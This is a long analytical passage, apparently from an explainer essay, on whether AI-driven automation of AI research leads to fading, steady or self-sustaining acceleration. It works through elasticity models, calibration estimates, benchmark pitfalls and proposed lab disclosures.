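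The first source of friction Lambert describes in his Interconnects essay is that experiments can correct a model only on the things they measure. Agents are already good at lowering a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, but a better score often doesn't make a model more useful to the people who work with it. Lambert argues that the best researchers make many improvements work together. He estimates that over 90 per cent of the challenge in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without making the model worse at other things.

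Lambert doesn't think adding more agents would remove this difficulty, because he expects more repetition and waste as their number grows. He also borrows Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", which holds that the further science gets in understanding intelligence, the harder the next step becomes. Still, in March 2026 he expected a year or more of rapid progress, and thought coding assistants were making formidable technical problems approachable. He disagrees with the compounding view's last claim, that each round of gains more than makes up for the growing difficulty.

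*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* illustrates weak feedback with a factory. A company spends $10 million a year making widgets, then spends $5 million on research into a better process. The new process is 3 per cent more efficient and saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself. The feedback is positive, because the savings could pay for more research, but it is far too small to sustain itself.

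Whether AI research resembles that factory depends on the returns to research, and the estimates that proponents rely on are too uncertain to settle the question. Lambert gives good reasons to expect losses, but he does not measure them, and a process that loses a lot at every step can still speed up if the gains are large enough.

### A faster pace set by the slowest task

Coding agents could also give AI research a single large speedup and no more after that. Suppose a research project takes ten days: two to write the code, seven to run the experiment and one to judge the result. An agent that writes the code instantly cuts the project to eight days, so the laboratory gets 1.25 times as much done. A far better coding agent the next year would not shorten the project further, because writing the code already takes no time. The pace stays at 1.25 times the original until something shortens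 the other eight days.

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times as fast. However large *s* grows, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1 / (1 − *p*). That limit is twofold if half the work stays at its old speed and twentyfold if only 5 per cent does, so a one-time speed-up can be very large.

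Anthropic relies on the same law in *When AI builds itself*, which sets out three possible futures.

| Scenario | Who does the research | What limits progress | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend stalls | People, with AI at about today's level | Missing judgement, or too few chips or too little energy | Unlikely |
| Compounding efficiency gains | Mostly AI, while people set directions and judge results | The parts of the work that have not sped up | Likeliest |
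| Full recursive self-improvement | AI, while people oversee and verify | Computing power, and the speed of finding more efficient methods | Plausible if trends continue |

Anthropic explains how the trend might stall. Growth that looks exponential may be the early part of an S-curve, which later flattens. More computing power and data may not give AI the judgement of a great researcher, in which case the field would have to wait for a new idea as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's leading models. Chip factories and power grids might also fail to keep up. But a chip shortage need not stop the loop if Forethought is right that better software alone might sustain the acceleration.

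The company considers a stall unlikely because every ability it can measure, including code quality and success on open-ended tasks, has so far followed the same rising curve. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude, reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. These results are good evidence of recent progress but weaker evidence about whether it will level off, since an S-curve also looks exponential until it starts to flatten.

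Anthropic thinks compounding efficiency gains are the most likely outcome because its own work already fits that pattern and its bottlenecks have begun to shift. Once Claude was producing much more code, human reviewers could not keep up. Employees also came up with far more ideas and projects than the company could pursue. Anthropic expects people to become so productive that a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

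This scenario's name is a little misleading if "compounding" suggests acceleration without limit, because Anthropic says that the parts of the process that have not sped up cap the overall pace. But it expects productivity to keep rising as organisations remove one bottleneck after another, rather than jump once and then hold steady. It argues that this could happen even if Claude never develops good research judgement. Great insights such as the Transformer arrive years apart, it says, and most other progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If setting the direction is only a small fraction of the work, each researcher can direct many more projects than before.

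A speed-up happens only once if some slow part of research stays slow. The compounding view holds instead that AI eventually takes over every research task that people do. Its proponents would point to Anthropic, which built an automated code reviewer when human review became too slow. In a retrospective test, the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's public website, enough to relieve human reviewers but not to replace them. If later versions catch nearly all the bugs, some other task will become the limit. A series of such one-time gains could look like continuous acceleration for years, but it would end at any task that AI could not take over or that a company chose to keep in human hands for safety.

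## The condition that separates compounding from fading

Eth and Davidson's Forethought report contains a toy model of a company whose AI does all the research. At first the company's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers hold enough ideas to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. But the easy ideas have been used up, so the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The doubling after that takes eighteen papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months, so progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

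If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes six weeks and the third less than five. Ideas still get harder to find, but the staff grows faster than the difficulty does. The tipping point is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, because the staff also doubles each time.

In a real laboratory, people still do part of the research, so doubling efficiency does not double the research effort. Simple algebra extends the condition to this case.

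### Deriving the condition

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency and *R* the research effort, which in Jones's model is simply the number of researchers. Then

improvements per year = *k* × *R*ᵃ × *A*ᵇ

where *k* is a constant. The exponents are elasticities, so 1 per cent more research effort produces about *a* per cent more improvements. Usually *a* is below 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *b* covers the effect of past progress on new progress. If *b* is 0, a fixed staff adds the same amount of efficiency every year. Adding 1 to an efficiency of 1 doubles it, but adding 1 to an efficiency of 100 is a gain of 1 per cent.

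Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = *k* × *R*ᵃ × *A*ᵇ⁻¹

If *b* is below 1, this rate falls as *A* rises with a fixed staff, which represents discoveries getting harder to make. Studies estimate that *b* is below 1 for software and AI algorithms, as it is for older industries.

Coding agents change this because *R* now depends on *A*. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same chips, and the more capable model adds to the research effort. Call capability *C*. Suppose that 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by *c* per cent, and that 1 per cent more capability raises research effort by *m* per cent. Then 1 per cent more efficiency raises research effort by *m* × *c* per cent, and improvements by *a* × *m* × *c* per cent. Past progress still has its direct effect, *b*, and the two effects add up to a total elasticity:

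*E* = *b* + (*a* × *m* × *c*)

The growth rate is now proportional to *A*ᴱ⁻¹, and everything depends on whether *E* is above or below 1.

| Total elasticity | Example | Growth rate after efficiency has quadrupled | What happens to progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0.5 | Half as high | Fades |
| Exactly 1 | 1 | Unchanged | Steady exponential growth |
| Above 1 | 1.5 | Twice as high | Self-sustaining acceleration |

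Fading progress can still be substantial. As Ord points out, an elasticity of 0.5 makes efficiency grow with the square of time, so yearly gains keep getting larger in absolute terms while shrinking in percentage terms.

With staff and chips held fixed, steady exponential growth needs an elasticity of exactly 1, which would be quite a coincidence. Eth and Davidson suggest it might happen anyway if governments restrained AI research whenever progress seemed too fast and relaxed the rules when it seemed too slow, much as they tightened and loosened COVID restrictions.

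The condition *E* > 1 is easier to check after some rearranging. Subtract *b* from both sides and divide by 1 − *b*, which is positive as long as *b* is below 1:

*a* / (1 − *b*) × *m* × *c* > 1

The product on the left is the strength of the feedback loop. Its first factor, *a* / (1 − *b*), is the return to research, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. We can estimate this ratio without knowing *a* and *b* separately. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate while research effort also grew, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In symbols, *a* times the growth rate of *R* equals (1 − *b*) times the growth rate of *A*. The return to research is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

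### Filling in the numbers

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, lab staff and the stock of chips have each grown roughly threefold a year.

For capability they use the ECI, on a scale where each extra point raises capability by the same proportion. Epoch AI's data then imply that 1 per cent more training compute goes with about 6.5 per cent more capability. If better algorithms are as good as more compute, *c* is also 6.5. In more familiar terms, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. (On another scale for capability *c* would be different, but *m* would change to match and their product would stay the same.)

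There is almost no direct evidence on *m*, the effect of capability on research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues work out how large it would need to be for gains to compound. With the other factors at 1 and 6.5, *m* must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means one more ECI point would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research that much more productive.

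They then compare this threshold with recent experience. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about fourfold. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, and the strength of the loop comes to a little under 0.6.

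At that strength, doubling efficiency raises research effort by just under half, but effort would have to double to keep progress from slowing. As long as the company keeps hiring, though, the loop can still more than double the gains from a bigger staff. If extra staff make the algorithms 1 per cent more efficient, better models add almost 0.6 per cent more, those gains add about another 0.3 per cent, and so on until the total is about 2.3 per cent.

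The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold uplift very likely an overestimate, and faster engineers raise total research effort by less than their own speed-up because research also uses chips. But the recent effect could be stronger than the average. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, it would be about 17 per cent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

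The return to research is also uncertain. The table below replaces the threefold yearly gain in efficiency with other published estimates and keeps everything else the same.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Productivity gain needed per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 18% | 0.5 |
| Threefold | Pretraining | 15% | 0.6 |
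| 3.5-fold | The whole process of building a model | 13% | 0.6 |
| Tenfold | The whole process of building a model | 7% | 1.2 |

The last row reverses the conclusion. With the same uplift, the loop passes the threshold once efficiency grows about sevenfold a year, and published estimates of efficiency growth fall both above and below that rate.

Research effort may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would bring the answer back down. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and agents, so Cunningham and colleagues could not weight this growth properly. They left it out because they thought agents probably still took a small share of the spending.

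The value of *c* depends on algorithms and compute being interchangeable, and they may not be if some improvements work only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping until the laboratory gets more chips. But they also suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing, and that with a fixed stock of chips they would look for methods suited to that stock.

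In METR's note on the paper, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, which seems fair. The calibration suggests that a self-sustaining acceleration over the past two years is somewhat unlikely, but it is much too rough for estimating how far away one is.

Better models also bring in revenue that buys more chips, which can strengthen the loop. The condition above leaves this out because it holds the number of chips fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic loop along with the links between different fields of research. In its model, growth becomes explosive if all the loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors was enough to produce a singularity, meaning growth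 without limit, within six years. A software loop that is too weak to produce explosive growth alone could therefore still do so in combination with others.

### The return to research after full automation

Eth and Davidson's *r* is the same return to research, but they come closer to predicting acceleration than Cunningham and colleagues do, mostly because the two papers consider different stages of automation.

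Once AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Research effort then rises in proportion to efficiency, so *m* × *c* equals 1 and the strength of the loop equals the return to research. Today, on the calibration above, *m* × *c* is a little under 0.6. If the return to research were 1.4, the loop's strength would be about 0.8 now and 1.4 after full automation. So a loop that is too weak to sustain itself today can become strong enough later, even if new ideas stay just as hard to find.

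Eth and Davidson drew their estimates from several fields, with central values of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They gave the most weight to image recognition, which had a range of 0.8 to 2.4. They then allowed up to a doubling for improvements that training-efficiency figures miss, such as better prompting, and perhaps another doubling for new abilities. This brought their best guess to between 1 and 4.

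Because growing computing power may account for some of this progress, Eth and Davidson then cut the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. This reduction matters because it moves the range from almost entirely above the threshold to both sides of it. Like the two upward adjustments before it, the reduction is a judgement rather than a measurement.

The same doubt about computing power applies to the estimates that Chan and colleagues took from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Applying such estimates to a fully automated laboratory also requires assuming that additional AI researchers stay useful when the number of experiments is limited. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) treat two conditions as necessary for an explosion: labour must be able to substitute for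 compute in this way, and improvement must outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Software could still improve a lot after full automation even if the return is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where the return is 0.7, AI has just taken over all research, and software efficiency doubles in the first month. Each later doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows from the start, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in a little under a year. With a return of 3, the doublings after the first month take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

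### Why a loop can pass the threshold and fall back

The derivation treated the elasticities as constants, but they can change as efficiency improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, and show how this could limit an acceleration to a growth spurt.

Suppose training a model takes 100 units of compute, split equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Doubling the efficiency of that process cuts its compute from 50 units to 25 and the total from 100 to 75. A second doubling brings the total to 62.5 and a third to about 56. The total cannot fall below 50, so overall efficiency can at most double, however good the AI becomes. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to the compute used in training instead of the time a project takes.

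The feedback loop weakens well before that limit. When the improved process accounts for half the cost, making it 1 per cent more efficient raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent. After the process doubles in efficiency, it accounts for a third of the cost, and after a second doubling, a fifth. The loop weakens in proportion to this share, because each improvement does less for the next model. A loop through this process that started with a strength of 1.2 would fall to 0.8 after one doubling. Progress would speed up again only if AI learned to improve the other process too.

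A low ceiling on possible improvement has a similar effect. Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on the chips. If they already use half of a chip's theoretical capacity, perfect kernels could only double the speed. Coding agents are well suited to this work because a program can quickly check whether a new kernel is correct and how fast it runs. A laboratory whose agents turned average kernels into nearly perfect ones might see a large one-time jump in efficiency. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by many factors of ten and may have much further to go.

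Cunningham and colleagues therefore want to know which kinds of algorithm AI is improving fastest. They expect AI to help more where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, than where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture. If the recent gains come mostly from work that is easy to check and has limited room for improvement, the loop is likely to weaken even if its measured strength is above 1 for a while. Ord argues more generally that, once the model allows for changing returns, no observation over a limited period can establish whether a process will explode, because that depends on how the returns develop at levels of ability that nobody has reached.

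### Acceleration in AI research alone

So far *C* has stood for ability in general, but the loop depends only on the abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities and distinguish them from broad capabilities, which matter for the rest of the economy. The condition for accelerating algorithmic efficiency does not include broad capability.

Whether a model's abilities in other fields also accelerate depends on how much each gain in efficiency improves them. Efficiency could double faster and faster while each doubling improved them less and less, for example because data from those fields ran short. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

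"Narrow" could still include a lot, probably software, games and much of mathematics, where answers are easy to verify. Gains there might also spread to other fields. A system built only to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which could quickly improve its abilities everywhere else.

The distinction also affects the calibration, because the ECI measures general ability while the loop depends on skill at AI research. If laboratories train their models specifically for AI research, research productivity could rise a lot with little change in the ECI. The gain per ECI point would then rise, and the past average of 9 per cent would be a poor guide.

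### Efficiency gains and capability gains

All these calculations treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

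Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks, all of which must be done. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. An agent that writes better code with the same computing power would usually be called more capable, but in this model it counts as more efficient.

With fixed staff and chips, AI progress can accelerate only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough, because very fast progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other. If only efficiency improves, the laboratory gets far more done on the tasks AI can handle but still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can take on more kinds of task, but the chips can't run any more AI researchers, so the same number must cover more work.

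Each has its own return to research, and both returns must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen, and finds an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. Comparing the two growth rates on a logarithmic scale gives a return of 1.07, barely over the threshold.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. If a model can do every task up to a certain length, and we know how much research work lies in longer tasks, we can calculate how fast the human share is shrinking from the growth in the time horizon. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. With the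 growth due to more computing power removed, this estimate gives a return of 3.45.

The inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. The capability condition held in 85 per cent of the runs, the efficiency condition in 56 per cent, and both together in 49 per cent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the runs. This goes against the common expectation that research judgement, or some other missing ability, will hold the loop back.

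The result is less surprising given what the model leaves out. The model includes computing power only as a way to run AI researchers, so a shortage of chips for experiments cannot slow progress. The capability estimate also assumes that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI, but choosing a promising research direction may take an expert ten minutes and still be beyond an AI that can complete a day of programming. The estimate of how much work lies in long tasks is based on only 15 tasks of more than four hours. When Tadepalli included all tasks over one hour, the key parameter fell from 1.31 to 0.52, which would lower the return on capability from 3.45 to about 1.4.

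The efficiency estimate is even less certain. The four estimates behind it range from 9 to 117 per cent a year on a logarithmic scale. The lowest counts only improvements that work equally well in small and large training runs, and used alone it would give a return of about 0.1. The highest is based on how fast the price of running openly available models fell over a short period, and would give about 1.4. Both conditions held in none of the simulation runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. Knowing this rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together.

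Changing the growth rate of efficiency also reversed the conclusion of Cunningham and colleagues, although they measure efficiency in training and Tadepalli measures it mainly in running a finished model. AI companies have much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much compute they have used to train their models since 2024, because outside estimates for those years are uncertain.

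## What each outcome would look like in the data

People outside the companies can't measure the strength of the feedback loop directly, but they do have benchmark scores, staff surveys and estimates of computing power. Each of the four outcomes implies a particular pattern in these numbers, so the data could show that it is wrong, provided people write the predictions down before the results come in.

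### Predictions that can fail

| Indicator | Levelling off | Steady exponential growth | One-time speed-up | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the time horizon | Gets longer | Stays the same | Gets shorter, then holds or lengthens again | Keeps getting shorter |
| Overall index (ECI points gained per year) | Falls | Stays the same | Rises, then holds or falls back | Keeps rising |
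| Uplift | Stops rising, or rises too slowly to offset harder ideas | With hiring, just offsets harder ideas | Jumps, then stops rising | Keeps rising, by 15 per cent or more per ECI point |
| Share of research led by AI | Stalls, or rises without speeding up the whole | No firm prediction | Rises, then stalls at tasks AI cannot do | Keeps rising, and the whole keeps speeding up |
| Progress per unit of compute (yearly multiple of algorithmic efficiency) | Falls | Stays the same | Rises, then holds or falls back | Keeps rising |

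Cunningham and colleagues calculated the 15 per cent threshold. It applies to research as a whole, so individual researchers' uplift would probably have to rise faster than that.

The pattern in the last column has to hold with staff and chips fixed, but companies will keep adding both, so analysts have to subtract their effect. Suppose efficiency used to triple every year while staff and chips also tripled. If all three now quadruple, the faster growth in staff and chips can explain the change. If efficiency quadruples while staff and chips still only triple, agents are a more likely cause, but a single rise would fit a one-time speed-up just as well as progress that keeps speeding itself up.

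Progress per unit of compute is the most useful row for this purpose, because the index and the time horizon also rise when a company trains a bigger model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report this measure for running models as well as for training them.

Uplift is harder to interpret because nobody knows how much of it turns into progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that overall progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. It interprets Anthropic's own estimate as requiring a speedup of something like fortyfold for the same doubling. A fourfold uplift would nearly double progress if the fivefold figure is right, but would fall far short if the fortyfold figure is.

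The share of research led by AI is even weaker evidence. It cannot pass 100 per cent, and a fully automated laboratory can still slow down. Anthropic reported a share of 26 per cent for August. Even if AI did that work instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast if everything else took as long as before. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog adds that such shares don't account for how AI changes what work a company does. If agents start writing daily summaries of experiment logs, which no company would have paid a person to do, the AI share rises but the research may go no faster.

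If growth in chips slowed but doubling times did not lengthen, it would be hard to argue that the feedback loop was fading. If efficiency gains rose once and then stayed level through several generations of better agents, that would be strong evidence against self-sustaining acceleration. A second and third rise would count against a one-time speed-up, although defenders of that view could reply that companies were removing one bottleneck after another, as Anthropic expects. Testing that reply would require knowing which tasks had sped up each time.

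### How long the curves stay together

Suppose some measure of ability doubles every four months. It grows 8-fold in one year and 64-fold in two.

Now let each doubling take 10 per cent less time than the last, so that they take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on. The first *n* doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months altogether. Twelve months are enough for about 3.4 doublings, or 10-fold growth, and twenty-four months for about 8.7, or 415-fold growth. (The formula never gets past 40 months, at which point the measure would be infinite. This is Solomonoff's toy model with gentler numbers.)

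A measure that will level off can start out the same way. The left-hand curve below is logistic, or S-shaped. It also doubles every four months at first, but it slows as it approaches a limit of 100 times its starting level.

| Time from start | Ceiling at 100 | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10 per cent shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 12 months | 7.6 | 8 | 10 |
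| 18 months | 19 | 23 | 51 |
| 24 months | 40 | 64 | 415 |
| 36 months | 85 | 512 | 3.8 million |

If the error bars span a factor of six, so that the highest plausible value is six times the lowest, a reading of 8 after one year could mean a true value anywhere from about 3.3 to 20. All three curves fall well within that range. The ranges for the accelerating and steady curves stop overlapping only just before the end of the second year, when the first runs from about 170 to 1,020 and the second from 26 to 157. Separating steady growth from the ceiling takes a third year. A higher ceiling would take longer to show, and data like these would not show one that was millions of times above the starting level, as Davidson and Houlden think possible for software.

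Testing more models narrows the range if their errors are independent. It helps much less if the errors have a common cause, such as a test with too few long tasks, because then every model's score is off in the same direction.

A one-time speed-up can look like the accelerating curve for even longer. If the measure doubles every four months during the first year and every 2.1 months after that, it reaches about 420 after two years, almost the same as the accelerating curve. But the accelerating curve's next doubling then takes only about 1.6 months, and a year later that curve is more than a hundred times higher than the one with the one-time speed-up.

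According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a wide range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That range excludes an unchanged pace, but it doesn't show whether the pace will rise again.

### Ways to misread a trend

Benchmark scores can speed up and then level off even when models improve at a steady rate. If the odds of solving a typical problem on a benchmark quadrupled every year, the score would go from 1.5 per cent to 6, 20, 50, 80, 94 and finally 98.5. The models would seem to take off in the first few years and stall in the last few.

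A score near the top of a test's range can also be too imprecise to show further progress. Anthropic reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. A much better model might have received the same result. Someone who tracked only cost could make the opposite mistake, seeing rapid progress and missing a plateau. Chan and colleagues point out that it could get cheaper every year to score 50 per cent on some test while the best achievable score stayed at 75.

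When models become too capable for a test to measure, researchers replace it with harder tasks, and the switch can distort the trend. Say an older model scored "at least 16 hours" on the old tasks but would manage 30 hours on the new ones. If its successor manages 60, comparing the published figures would give an almost fourfold gain, though the real gain is twofold. Researchers can avoid this error by running the older model on the new tasks with the same agent software as its successor, since Chan and colleagues note that results also depend on that software and on how the task is set up.

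Choosing a break date after seeing the data can make one good model look like a lasting change in the trend. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about Mythos Preview, Anthropic calculated how much faster its models' ECI scores had risen after different releases. Growth was 1.86 times as fast as before with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast with the break at Opus 4.6. The period after the later break covers only the two months up to the release of Mythos Preview, so that model largely determines the higher figure.

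Picking the date with a statistical procedure is better than picking it by eye, but it does not remove the problem. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress accelerated by 90 per cent in April 2024 when measured by the ECI, and by 40 per cent in October 2024 when measured by METR's time horizon, so the date and size of the change depend on the measure. Scores for single models are also imprecise. The range for Gemini 3 Pro, the top model in the accompanying table, is almost seven points wide, and the leading score took about five months to rise that far in 2024 and 2025. It would be safer to name a date and a threshold in advance and then wait for several new models.

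Both of those breaks also came before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. Epoch AI connects them with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A real acceleration can have little to do with coding agents.

The Mythos jump shows how extra compute can look like better research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the jump at about eight ECI points, based on a reading from a chart. Under the relationship Cunningham and colleagues use between compute and the ECI, 3.4 times as much training compute would add eight points with no new ideas. Leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a larger class of model than Opus. If so, the essay argues, progress may slow again as compute returns to its trend, though it might stay somewhat faster than before. The essay also raises the possibility that Anthropic's internal scores are higher for its own models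 than Epoch AI's independent scores would be.

Even a measure of efficiency does not fully separate the effect of new ideas from the effect of more chips. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run with thirty times the compute. If a company adopted the Transformer and then only bought more chips, its measured efficiency could therefore quadruple.

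Changes in how long companies wait to release their models can also distort public measures of progress. Suppose a company improves its models at a constant rate but, over the course of a year, cuts the delay before release from six months to two. The public sees sixteen months of progress in twelve and measures a speed-up of a third. If the company instead holds a model back, public scores stall and then jump. And because a company's staff often work with unreleased models, a real acceleration would show up late in public scores.

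### What outsiders ask laboratories to publish

Cunningham and colleagues think the most important empirical work on the subject is arguably to estimate the strength of the loop, track it and extrapolate when it might cross 1. Most of the data they lack is ordinary accounting data. They want companies to publish their spending on staff, experiments and agents over time, with staff broken down by seniority and by whether they are researchers or engineers.

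These shares matter because research effort grows at the average rate of its inputs, weighted by what the company spends on each. Suppose staff and experimental compute triple every year, while compute for agents grows 100-fold in six months, about the growth OpenAI reported in agents' share of its research compute. Total effort would grow about 1.8-fold over that period if agents averaged 1 per cent of spending, and 2.6-fold if they averaged 10 per cent. With efficiency still tripling every year, the return to research would be about 0.9 in the first case and below 0.6 in the second. The company could probably tell from its accounts which case is closer.

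Total R&D spending would work instead if the company also supplied a price index. No existing index fits, because the price of computing falls every year while researchers' pay does not.

Other questions need experiments. A company could test whether a shortage of chips would hold back a larger research staff by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Cunningham and colleagues also want a randomised trial of how much more researchers achieve with a more capable model than with a less capable one. Most uplift figures compare working with AI to working without it, whereas the strength of the feedback loop depends on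 how much the next improvement adds.

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures, about half of which mainly concern whether people can still oversee the work. Those that bear on the pace of progress include researcher headcount, the distribution of compute and the share of R&D spending that goes to compute, all of which they consider fairly easy to report. They also suggest using software to classify what researchers are doing. A shift from writing code to checking agents' work would be strong evidence of automation, but to detect it this way, the company would have to monitor its employees' screens.

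Chan and colleagues warn that each measure can mislead. Headcount might fall because AI has taken over the work or because funding has run out. It might also rise as automation advances, since people become more valuable as long as some tasks still need them. Surveys can miss gains on tasks that researchers no longer think of as part of their job. They therefore recommend reading the measures together. For sensitive figures, they suggest confidential reports to governments, with perhaps only industry-wide totals published.

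Epoch AI worries that forecasters extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the US database of occupations, lists more than sixty research tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement. The ratings are the authors' impressions, and AI might do research in ways that skip some of the tasks. But if someone repeated the ratings every few months, and a group of tasks stayed at 1 or 2 while the rest reached 5, that is what we would expect to see from a one-time speed-up.

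AISI's November primer discusses what evidence would help governments and the public track automation. It raises the concern that AI could advance faster than anyone can measure its abilities, assess the risks and test safeguards.

Anthropic has started to publish some of this data. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, gives a snapshot of how much of its AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. The company plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. This would help with the problem that a company reporting on itself chooses the definitions.

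Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants outside auditors to check regular reports on how much compute goes to AI R&D, safety research and serving customers. He proposes this as a first step towards slowing AI development, and argues that any limit on research would be easy to evade with chips that nobody monitors. The same audit would help people who only want to know how fast AI is progressing, since it would show how much of a jump in ability came with extra compute.

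Forecasts are a partial substitute for all this data. In METR's 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would speed up threefold by 2029, and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave 8 per cent. In the earlier example, where effective compute grew twelvefold a year, a threefold acceleration would mean twelvefold growth every four months, or roughly 48 ECI points a year instead of 16. Because METR fixed the size and deadline of the speed-up beforehand, nobody can move the break date afterwards. A single large speed-up would also pass this test, so researchers would have to check whether growth then sped up again without more staff or chips.

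## Whether computing power limits the loop

A coding agent can write a filter for near-duplicate pages in minutes, but testing the filter still occupies chips for a week. If a laboratory with enough chips for ten such tests at a time increases its number of AI researchers a thousandfold, it will have far more ideas but can still test only ten at once. Sceptics conclude that the loop would stall until the laboratory bought more chips. Proponents expect the larger workforce to choose better tests, learn more from small ones and get more calculation out of each chip.

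### What extra labour achieves on fixed chips

Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs a company uses when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

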